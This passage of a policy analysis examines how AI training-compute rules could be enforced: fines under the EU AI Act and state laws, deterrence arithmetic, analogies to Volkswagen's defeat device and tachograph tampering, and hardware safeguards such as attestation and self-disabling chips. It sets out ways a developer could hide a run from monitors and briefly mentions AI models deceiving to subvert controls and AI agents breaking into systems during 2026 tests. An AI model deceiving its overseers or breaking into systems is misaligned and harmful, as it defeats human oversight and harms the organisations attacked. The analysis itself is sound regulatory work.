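The EU's wording is the broadest. The Commission can fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. That would cover handing over logs from altered chips, but not the alteration itself. The company might, however, already have broken the separate duty to notify the Commission of its model.

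The state laws define false statements more narrowly. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A false operation count isn't obviously a statement about catastrophic risk, so a prosecutor would have to show the connection.

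If a developer promised in its safety framework not to alter its chips' firmware or logs, breaking that promise would violate SB 53. But the developer writes the framework and could leave the promise out.

SB 53 requires developers to report any incident in which a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The law has no equivalent provision for a developer that subverts a regulator's monitoring.

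General criminal law may fill part of the gap. Under US federal law, a person who falsifies or destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison. But the reporting duties for large AI developers are currently in state law, so a company could falsify its records without obstructing any federal investigation.

### Gains that the fines can deter

If the chance of detection is 95%, a $1 million fine deters a company only from violations worth less than $950,000. The EU's maximum fine depends on the company's turnover. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a useful example because it published its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026.

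In August, Reuters cited an unnamed source who put Anthropic's annual revenue run rate above $65 billion. A run rate is unaudited and scales recent revenue up to a full year. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives a run rate of $81 billion for the end of October. Actual revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

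| Basis of the fine | Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| State law, first violation | $1 million | $950,000 |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $2.85 million |
| EU, Anthropic's 2025 revenue | $138 million | $131 million |
| EU, $65 billion run rate | $1.95 billion | $1.85 billion |
| EU, $81 billion run rate | $2.43 billion | $2.31 billion |

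The EU law refers to turnover in "the preceding financial year", so the Commission can't use a run rate. If this means the year before the fine, as in EU competition law, a fine on Anthropic in 2026 could not exceed $138 million. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.2 billion. If it earned another $20 billion in the last quarter, in line with its October run rate, a fine in 2027 could be up to about $1.6 billion.

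Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* interprets turnover as that of the whole group, so a developer that belongs to a larger group could face a higher fine. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be over $12 billion.

The actual fine could be much lower than any of these figures. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce the fine.

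State fines could add up if one hidden run made several documents false and the courts counted each document as a separate violation. If the run affected four quarterly risk summaries and a transparency report in each of the three states, the maximum would be $5 million in California and $13 million each in New York and Illinois, or $31 million in total. This would still be far too little to deter the hypothetical company, which stands to gain $200 million.

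### What a concealed run could be worth

Nobody appears to have published a good estimate of what a company could gain by concealing a large training run. The gain depends on whether the company could have trained the same model legally. If the law only required it to report the run, it could have had the model anyway, so it gains only the benefits of secrecy, such as avoiding a delay or keeping its plans from competitors. If it needed a license and the regulator would have refused, the gain could be the model's entire value.

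Anthropic's accounts give a sense of what a delay could cost. Its run rate rose by $10 billion in October 2026. If a concealed run let a company of this size achieve that growth one month earlier, the company would earn about $830 million in additional revenue. Computing and infrastructure took up 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, so about $375 million would remain after those costs. At Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 10%, the additional revenue would yield $83 million in profit.

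These sums are an illustration. A single model rarely explains all of a company's growth, and a report to a regulator might cause no delay. But a much smaller gain would still exceed the state fines. At a run rate of $81 billion, a company takes in $950,000 about every six minutes.

Investors' expectations could increase the gain further. Anthropic's share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including stock options and similar securities. If a hidden run raised such a valuation by 0.2%, shareholders would gain $3 billion on paper, more than the maximum EU fine in the table. They could also lose far more than the fine if the run were discovered and investors reacted badly.

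Research on share prices suggests that this reaction depends on who was harmed. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so reputational damage added little. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that companies that had misled investors about their finances suffered reputational losses more than seven times their legal penalties. A hidden training run mainly puts outsiders at risk, so it is more like pollution, unless the company also misled its investors or customers.

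### Delays, bonuses and lost business

Companies usually pay a penalty years after they make the gain. If a company discounts future money at a rate r per year and pays after t years, it complies when:

p × f / (1 + r)^t > G

At a discount rate of 20%, which is plausible for a fast-growing company, an expected EU penalty of $2.31 billion in eight years is worth about $540 million today. A fine based on turnover partly offsets this discounting because it grows with the company.

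Limited liability weakens the threat of a fine for companies that can't pay, but leading developers may have plenty of cash. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, enough to pay any of the fines in the table. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that involved no cash, so the loss is weak evidence that a large fine would bankrupt it.

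The people who decide to tamper may also bear little of the cost. Suppose a manager owns 0.01% of the company's shares and will receive a $5 million bonus if a model is ready on time. The manager's share of a $2.43 billion fine would be $243,000. The manager would therefore profit even if inspectors were certain to catch the company, unless someone took back the bonus or prosecuted the manager. The penalty sections of the three state laws provide only for civil penalties against companies.

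The company would gain more from cheating if it suspected a rival of cheating, since honesty might lose it customers. But the threat of losing a licence or major contracts can deter a company more than a fine. At an annual revenue run rate of $81 billion, a one-month suspension would cost $6.75 billion, nearly three times the maximum EU fine. The company would still have to pay many of its suppliers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reports computing and infrastructure commitments of about $900.9 billion. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could be a stronger threat than the fine.

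### Volkswagen's diesel software

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how a large company can misjudge these risks. In 2006, its engineers were developing a diesel engine for the American market. According to the company's 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department, supervisors realised they couldn't meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and also make a car that would sell well, so they had engineers write software that recognised an official emissions test.

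Official tests took place indoors on rollers, with the car following a fixed pattern of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software let the emission controls work fully during a test but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx.

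Volkswagen itself had installed and approved the software, so a check for unauthorised changes would have found nothing. The first affected cars went on sale in the United States in 2008, and the company eventually sold about 590,000 there and 11 million worldwide.

Independent road tests led to the discovery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars. The engineers drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of NOx and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed tests in a California state laboratory.

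California's regulator and the EPA asked for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014 for a software update. California tested the updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models. In August 2015, an employee told California officials about the test-cheating software, against supervisors' instructions, according to the plea agreement. Volkswagen formally admitted using it on 3 September, about seven years after sales began and 16 months after the road tests became public.

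Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in the United States, on top of settlements of up to $14.7 billion that included buying back cars. The scandal cost the company more than €30 billion in total.

In 2018, prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen only €5 million, the maximum under German law, but also confiscated €995 million as the economic benefit of the offence. If this figure is roughly what Volkswagen gained, a company that knew the eventual cost would have cheated only if it thought the chance of being caught was below about 3%.

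A very large penalty deters a company only if the company expects it before breaking the rule, and Volkswagen apparently expected a much smaller one than it received. In 2016, responding to shareholders' lawsuits, the company said that the highest comparable American fine had been $100 million, for about 1.1 million Hyundai and Kia cars. At the same rate of $91 a car, the fine for Volkswagen's 590,000 American cars would have been about $54 million.

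The managers paid a small part of the company's losses. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time, agreed in 2021 to pay Volkswagen €11.2 million for failing to investigate properly, while insurers paid about €270 million. Winterkorn denied wrongdoing. However, an American judge sentenced the engineer James Liang to 40 months in prison and the manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years, and in May 2025 a German court gave prison sentences to two former managers.

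American regulators had punished similar conduct before. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled claims that 1.3 million engines contained software that reduced emission controls on the motorway. They paid civil penalties of $83.4 million, or about $64 an engine, and other costs of around $1 billion. One of them, Cummins, paid a $1.675 billion penalty in 2024 in a case that included about 630,000 pickup-truck engines with defeat devices. Authorities said it had supplied these engines from 2013 to 2019, continuing for several years after the Volkswagen scandal.

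AI chip firmware could detect an audit in a similar way. It might count every operation when an inspector runs a standard test program, but only half during ordinary training. Inspectors would therefore need to measure the chips during normal work and compare the firmware's count with evidence from outside the chip.

### Tachographs and diesel emission controls

A tachograph records when a lorry is moving, so officials can check whether its driver rests enough. EU rules generally limit driving to nine hours a day and require a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. If a driver holds a magnet against the motion sensor, the tachograph will record rest while the lorry is travelling. The driver can then make more deliveries, and the haulage company may save on wages.

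EU tachograph law relies heavily on tamper evidence. Seals protect the connection between the sensor and the tachograph, and approved workshops must inspect the equipment at least every two years. National authorities must check at least 3% of drivers' working days. A driver who cheats on 200 days a year will almost certainly have some of those days checked, but the checks may miss the fraud because successful manipulation leaves a normal-looking record. The number of detected cases therefore doesn't show how common the fraud is.

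Regulators responded by adding an independent measurement. Since June 2019, new lorries have had tachographs that record the vehicle's position by satellite, so officers can compare that record with the motion data. Roadside equipment can also read certain warnings from a passing lorry, including power interruptions and conflicts between the sensors. Officers use these warnings to choose which lorries to stop, but the EU doesn't allow automatic fines based on them.

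The EU also treats using a device to falsify tachograph records as one of the most serious infringements in road transport. A haulage company can lose its licence for this, even if officers can't establish how many extra hours its drivers worked.

Owners of diesel vehicles have a different reason to tamper. Removing the filters and catalysts that reduce pollution can save money on maintenance or increase power. *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), an EPA report based on its enforcement investigations, estimated that over about ten years Americans had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks, about 15% of those originally certified with the controls. The EPA expected the altered trucks to emit an extra 570,000 tons of NOx over their lifetimes.

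Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency checked 3,735 lorries for emissions cheating in late 2017 and found it in 293, or 7.8%. Officers don't necessarily stop lorries at random, so the national rate may have been different. Operators had ten days to repair the emissions system before they faced a £300 fine and a ban on using the lorry. The fine would have done little to deter an operator who expected this grace period.

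The US Clean Air Act makes tampering a separate offence. It prohibits anyone from knowingly removing or disabling a vehicle's emission controls after its sale. It also prohibits making, selling or installing parts whose main effect is to defeat those controls, if the person knows or should know what the parts are for. The EPA doesn't have to prove how much pollution the vehicle caused. Similarly, an AI law could prohibit altering a chip's counter or breaking its seal without permission, and prosecutors wouldn't have to reconstruct what the company trained.

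Fines under the Clean Air Act also increase with the number of vehicles. By 2015, the maximum was $37,500 per vehicle for a manufacturer or dealer and $3,750 for most other people. If a regulator could fine a company up to $37,500 for each altered AI chip, it would not need to know the value of the training run. A company that altered 29,000 chips would face a fine of up to $1.09 billion, and one that altered 100,000 would face up to $3.75 billion.

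The hundreds of thousands of altered trucks show that a separate offence doesn't deter people who are unlikely to be caught. The government may also choose not to prosecute. In January 2026, the US Justice Department announced it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems, though civil cases could continue.

### Electricity meters and power-station chimneys

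Household electricity meters show that seals can work at a very large scale. American utilities lose about 5% of the electricity they transmit and distribute, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Much of this turns into heat in the wires, so theft must account for less than 5% of the electricity, even though customers could often open the meters at their homes unobserved.

Seals are only part of the explanation. A utility can compare the electricity it sends to a neighbourhood with the total on customers' bills. It usually owns the meters, can replace them and can disconnect a customer who tampers. A household can gain at most the cost of its electricity. An AI developer owns its chips and may gain hundreds of millions of dollars, so power stations are a closer comparison.

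From 1995, the US Acid Rain Program limited sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations. Each company needed one allowance for every ton it emitted, and could buy allowances from other companies. Large coal-fired plants had to fit monitors in their chimneys, test them regularly and send hourly data to the EPA every quarter.

A company that emitted more than its allowances permitted had to pay $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and give up an allowance from the following year. Allowances mostly cost less than $200 in the programme's first eight years, so the penalty was usually at least ten times the cost of complying, and the total increased with the size of the violation. The EPA has reported compliance rates close to 100%.

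Gaps in the data rarely helped a company. The EPA required plants to fill short gaps with estimates based on nearby readings, and to use higher estimates as gaps became longer or more frequent. If a monitor worked less than 80% of the time, the plant had to assume the maximum possible concentration for the missing hours. A regulator could apply the same rule to AI chips by counting every missing hour as an hour of training at full speed. Honest companies could accept this for occasional faults, and a company that deleted three days of logs would only increase its reported total.

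The compliance rate alone doesn't prove that the monitors were accurate, because it comes from the same monitors. Satellites provided a separate check. Fioletov, McLinden and colleagues (2011), in *Estimation of SO2 Emissions Using OMI Retrievals*, found that sulphur dioxide near the largest American sources had fallen by about 40% between 2005–2007 and 2008–2010. The plants' own reports showed a fall of 46%.

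Power stations were easier to monitor than lorries because there were fewer of them and they couldn't move. AI data centres share these advantages. But a regulator can compare a power station's emissions with the sulphur in its coal, whereas a data centre's electricity use sets only a loose limit on hidden computation. A regulator of AI chips would therefore depend more on the integrity of the chips.

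### The cost of stronger deterrence

A regulator could strengthen deterrence through larger penalties, more inspections, rewards for whistleblowers or more tamper-resistant chips. The table compares these options for the hypothetical company and its $200 million gain, starting from a $1 million fine and a 95% chance of detection. The costs assume $2 per chip-hour and $30,000 per chip.

| Remedy | Change needed to deter the company | Approximate cost |
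|---|---|---|
| Larger penalties | Raise the fine to $211 million | Little to administer; greater harm from wrongful fines |
| More inspections | Not enough at a $1 million fine, even with certain detection | 300 checks use $1.4 million of chip time, plus about four months of an inspector's work |
| Whistleblower rewards | Not enough at a $1 million fine | 10–30% of the fine, payable only after a successful case |
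| Tamper resistance | Make tampering cost about $2,000 per chip | $30–150 million if protection adds 1–5% to chip prices |

Larger penalties are the cheapest remedy in this example because detection is already likely, but they also increase the harm from mistakes. If inspectors wrongly found violations at 0.4% of honest companies, a $211 million fine would cost each honest company an average of about $840,000. Courts may also limit fines, because the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines and the AI Act requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive.

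Confiscating the gain would allow a much smaller fine. The company then keeps G only if it escapes detection and pays f only if it doesn't, so it complies when:

p × f > (1 − p) × G

At a detection probability of 95%, a fine of $10.5 million is enough to deter a gain of $200 million. Even the current $1 million cap would deter gains of up to $19 million. As in Volkswagen's German case, the authorities would not need to estimate the gain until after the offence. But the required fine is very sensitive to the detection probability, and at 50% it would again have to exceed $200 million.

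More inspections therefore matter most if the real detection probability is well below 95%, which is quite possible given how easily researchers have defeated seals. Inspections also have drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist on-chip checks even if the information collected isn't private, and recommend collecting only limited information, such as whether a run has crossed the threshold. That would protect trade secrets but leave investigators with less evidence.

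Whistleblowers can reveal violations that inspectors don't know how to recognise. Suppose 30 employees know about a hidden run and each has a 3% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will report it is 60%. Raising each employee's chance to 10% increases this to 96%. Colleagues may influence one another or share the same fear of retaliation, so the true figures could be lower.

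There is good evidence that rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare cases but only 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare fraud often involves government money, and whistleblowers can receive a share of what the government recovers. Healthcare may also differ in other ways that contribute to the gap.

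The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The government has a similar programme for vehicle safety, which in 2021 awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. Copying the SEC's threshold into California's AI law would achieve very little, because the law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

California and Illinois protect AI whistleblowers but don't offer them rewards. Their AI laws protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who notices altered chips may not qualify, although general whistleblower laws could still apply. California's legislature also removed contractors from SB 53's protections, according to its analysis of the bill. Outside contractors may install and repair the servers that hold the chips.

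Greater tamper resistance is the only remedy in the table that could deter the company without a larger fine. How strong it must be depends on how many chips the company has to alter. If it altered 29,000 chips and trained for 100 days, tampering would have to cost almost $6,900 per chip. Manufacturers would also need years to replace the chips already in use, whereas a legislature could raise the maximum fine with a single amendment.

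## Rules for which later detection comes too late

Because penalties won't deter every violation, the argument from deterrence also assumes that any harm the developer does before detection is tolerable.

Suppose the hypothetical company reports its training run three months late. The regulator can still obtain the correct figure, examine the model and fine the company. The delay may have mattered, but the regulator gets the information the rule was supposed to provide.

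Once a company publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, a court can order the company to delete its own copies but can't recall the others. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes under half an hour to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Harm can also begin before release, as in the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

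Even a small failure rate matters if the harm is irreversible. Suppose there are ten developers, and each has a 1% chance per year of breaking the rule despite the penalties. The chance of at least one violation is about 10% in a year and 63% in ten years. A regulator could tolerate late reports at that rate, but not releases of a model that helps people make biological weapons.

### Past use and future use

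Petrie and Aarne distinguish between claims about what chips have done and guarantees about what they will do. Suppose that in June the regulator asks whether the company did an unreported run in May. The regulator can find the answer in signed logs, and intact seals give it a reason to trust them. If the seals are broken, the regulator knows not to rely on the logs, so tamper evidence is enough for this purpose.

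Suppose the company promises in June not to do such a run in July. Intact seals in June don't guarantee this, because the company could open its servers on 1 July. The chips could have firmware that blocks the run, but the company might remove that firmware. For the hardware to guarantee the promise, a chip must stop working before anyone can disable the firmware. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a tamper response that disables the chip permanently.

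A compliance-minded developer's promise has some value even without this hardware, because the company expects to pay a penalty for breaking it.

### Three rules on training runs

A duty to report after training concerns only past use. Tamper evidence is sufficient for enforcing it if the penalties are large enough, but current fines are often too small.

A regulator can also check afterwards whether a company reported a run before starting it, by comparing the date of the report with the start date in the chips' logs, but it can't recover the advance notice. If it wanted the notice only to prepare questions, it can still ask them late, but a report that arrives after a dangerous run is no use for seeking a court order to stop it.

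A legislature could enforce a ban on unlicensed training through penalties alone, just as it punishes unlicensed driving without requiring cars to check for a licence. This is reasonable if most violations do limited harm. The case for chips that block unlicensed training is much stronger if a single run could do irreversible harm.

To block a run that exceeds a limit, a chip needs a measure of the run's size. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processors would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. They would add up the receipts as results moved between chips, and block any operation that would take the total past the limit.

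A simpler method is to limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed without a licence. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations. A developer could try to evade the limit by building a model from several networks that rarely communicate and training each on a separate cluster. Petrie and colleagues expect this to work only partly, because using smaller networks makes the model perform worse.

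### The objection from catastrophe

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a 2024 memo on the same proposal, argues that penalties after the fact may be inadequate for AI because a catastrophe could have such far-reaching consequences that punishing the company afterwards would be pointless. The memo therefore calls for chips that become permanently inoperable if anyone bypasses their checks, even by sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and colleagues add that a violation might leave nobody able to punish the violator.

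This objection has little force against rules like California's, which require developers to provide information about a training run but not to get permission for it. It is much stronger against a licensing rule designed to prevent catastrophes. A penalty could still deter the company, because it decides before any catastrophe happens. But this works only if the company expects that someone will be able to impose the penalty, and the company can't lose more than it has, which may be tiny compared with the harm to everyone else.

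The best counterargument to this concern is that regulators could detect a violation before it does harm. A large training run takes weeks or months, so frequent checks could expose it in time to stop it.

### Timeline of a 100-day run

Suppose the company alters 29,000 of its chips and uses them for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations, completing 1% each day. The table assumes that the regulator checks at equal intervals, that the run starts at a random point between two checks, and that every check reveals the tampering. The regulator then needs 30 days to investigate and obtain an order to stop the run.

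| Interval between checks | Average day of the first check | Latest day of the first check | Chance of a check during the run | Chance of stopping the run before day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 183 | 365 | 27% | 19% |
| Three months | 46 | 91 | 100% | 77% |
| One day | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Yearly checks might still expose the run if the tampering left a lasting trace, but usually only after the company had finished the model. With daily checks, the order would arrive around day 31, when 31% of the computation was complete.

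Attestation software could check all 100,000 chips every day. Physical inspectors could check only a sample, but inspecting even one random chip a day would give them a 95% chance of finding an altered chip by day 9. But the two kinds of check detect different things.

| How the company hides the run | What physical inspection can reveal | What remote attestation can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Loading unapproved firmware | Probably nothing, because the seals are intact | An unfamiliar hash or a missing answer |
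| Altering circuit boards | Broken seals or changed parts | Possibly nothing, unless opening the enclosure destroyed a key |
| Copying the chips' signing keys | Signs that someone opened the servers | Nothing, because forged reports pass the check |
| Exploiting a flaw in approved firmware while it runs | Nothing | Nothing, if the chip measures firmware only at start-up |
| Using undeclared chips in a declared building | Chips that are missing from the list | Nothing |

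A regulator would therefore need both kinds of check. More frequent checks wouldn't help against an attack that neither kind can detect, such as one that exploits the firmware flaw in the table. Signed logs might reveal the run in that case, but only if the attacker couldn't also falsify what the chips recorded.

The company could also finish before investigators do. If it used all 100,000 chips, it would need 29 days, so a 30-day investigation that began on the first day would still be under way. A company with a million similar chips would need less than three days.

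The regulator could order a temporary pause as soon as a check failed and investigate afterwards. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing 29,000 chips for a day would cost the company about $1.4 million, and pausing all 100,000 would cost $4.8 million. These amounts are small compared with the cost of a catastrophe, but honest companies would also have to pay them after false alarms. The regulator would need the legal power to order a pause within hours.

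A pause order also works only if the company obeys it. A covert violator probably would, because it can no longer hide the run, but an open violator could ignore the order and finish training. A company that obeys would still keep the partly trained model, which may be nearly as capable as the finished one if training stopped at 90% of the threshold. Frequent checks are therefore a good answer to the memo for long runs by companies that obey orders, but a weak one for short runs or when a partly trained model is already dangerous.

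### Honest faults and repairs

A chip that disables itself doesn't depend on the company obeying an order. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to build one:

- Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip. Engineers could add them without changing the chip itself, which makes this option suitable for retrofits.
- Antifuses are tiny elements that start disconnected and become permanently connected when a high voltage passes through them. Designers could spread thousands or millions across a chip so that it would stop working once they connected. This has to be part of the chip's original design.
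- Nanothermite, a material that reacts rapidly and gives off intense heat, could destroy important parts of the chip. This is the most experimental of the three.

All three are designed to be irreversible, so a false trigger could destroy a chip. At $30,000 per chip, a false-trigger rate of 0.1% a year would mean the hypothetical company lost 100 chips a year, worth $3 million. A fault that affected many chips at once would be much worse. If a cooling failure set off the sensors around 10,000 chips, the company could lose $300 million of hardware within hours.

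The choice between security and reliability is especially clear when the power fails. If the sensors stop working without power, an attacker can cut the power and then open the enclosure. The memo suggests a circuit that needs power to keep the nanothermite from igniting, so a complete loss of power would destroy the chip. However, a flat battery in a warehouse would also destroy it.

A hostile state or a criminal might also trigger the response deliberately and, if they could do it remotely, destroy the company's entire $3 billion stock of chips. Petrie and colleagues list protection against such large-scale attacks as a design constraint, along with a tolerable false-positive rate and limited disruption to maintenance.

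Maintenance would cost more because technicians couldn't open an enclosure without disabling the chip. They could still replace the whole unit, as Petrie and colleagues propose for enclosures with one chip each. But if the company had to scrap 1,000 otherwise repairable chips a year, it would lose another $30 million annually.

Automatic enforcement can also block lawful work. If a developer only has to prove what it did, it can help organise its computations so they are easy to verify. Chips that enforce the rule automatically need a program that correctly classifies any future workload, which Petrie and colleagues consider a harder software problem.

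### Licences and central power over chips

A renewable licence can stop a chip without destroying it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and works as follows:

1. The block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
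2. It generates a nonce, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops performing its function.

An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. The blocks store only the authority's public key, so there is no secret to steal from the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. The paper presents an architecture rather than a working chip, so the design is so far supported more by calculations than by tests.

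Licence periods must be short to be useful. Petrie and Aarne note that a company with three-month licences could ignore a new rule for three months. In that time, it could reach the threshold three times by using all its chips. Licences lasting only a day or two would prevent this, but would make the company depend on constant renewals.

Whoever issues the licences can therefore shut down the company's chips by refusing to renew them. A government might use this power to punish a company for something unrelated to safety. An attacker who stole the authority's private key could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the key could permanently disable all the chips. Petrie suggests backing up the key in different places, using separate keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to approve each use of a key. Licences valid for several days would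 also give operators time to restore communications after a network failure.

Petrie and colleagues rightly argue that governments could already exert similar control by allowing only licensed cloud providers to buy powerful chips, but a system that needs only a withheld signature would be easier to misuse. They propose letting owners return permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size, so that no authority could impose unlimited restrictions. Petrie and Aarne identify a major drawback, which is that the authority can't fix a security flaw in the minimal version without the owners' cooperation.

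### Development times

Most published estimates depend on chip makers' cooperation. The table includes tamper evidence for comparison.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Development of adequate hardware security by leading firms | 18 months to 4 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | A tamper-evident enclosure that could be retrofitted | 1–3 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | Deployment through firmware or retrofits, if integration is straightforward | 2–4 years |
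| Petrie and Aarne | Integrated hardware, including the time to displace older chips | 3.7–7.9 years |
| Ansari | Development and widespread deployment of on-chip metering | 5.5–8 years |

Ansari's figures, from April 2026, are the most recent but aren't independent. He takes the 18 months to four years from the CNAS report and adds its four years for deployment. If chip makers began work in January 2027, Petrie and Aarne's range for integrated hardware would end between September 2030 and late 2034.

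The 2–4 year estimate is for a research programme on tamper evidence. Petrie and Aarne suggest a separate project for tamper response strong enough to stop a state that attacks openly, so the shorter estimate shouldn't be used for that standard. A compliance-minded company is a weaker opponent, but nobody appears to have published an estimate for chips that need to withstand only companies.

The 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. But in his 2026 review, Ansari still ranks hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature mechanisms and cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

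### A staged path

CNAS proposes beginning with firmware that checks operating licences on exported chips, then moving to tamper-evident and eventually tamper-proof hardware. It recommends paying outside experts to attack the mechanisms before anyone relies on them in more hostile settings, starting with a public prize for finding flaws in today's chips.

A regulator of domestic companies could use a different order, because it can inspect data centres and may not need licences at first. It could tie each step to evidence that the previous one was inadequate:

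| Protection | Conditions that could justify it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary seals, attestation and signed logs | The law requires reports, and late detection does limited harm |
| Tamper-evident enclosures with frequent random checks | Tests show that inspectors miss attacks on ordinary seals |
| Renewable licences checked by firmware | The law requires permission, and companies could finish runs before regulators can stop them |
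| Chips that disable themselves after tampering | One unlicensed run could cause irreversible harm, companies could bypass the firmware, and trials show few false triggers |

Evidence for the last step might arrive years before the hardware is ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that there may not be enough time if work begins only after a catastrophic event. Research could start earlier without committing a regulator to use the results. Petrie and Aarne put the cost of a major outside research effort at $10 million to $100 million, at most about 3% of the price of the hypothetical company's chips. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends a publicly funded, open programme for this kind of work.

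Manufacturers could also build stronger protections into chips and leave them inactive until regulators need them. CNAS points out that governments could require such dormant security features in powerful chips. Regulators could then respond to a new danger in perhaps weeks instead of years. But a dormant off-switch still creates a risk of theft or misuse, so the rules for activating it and the division of its keys would have to be settled before the chips went on sale.
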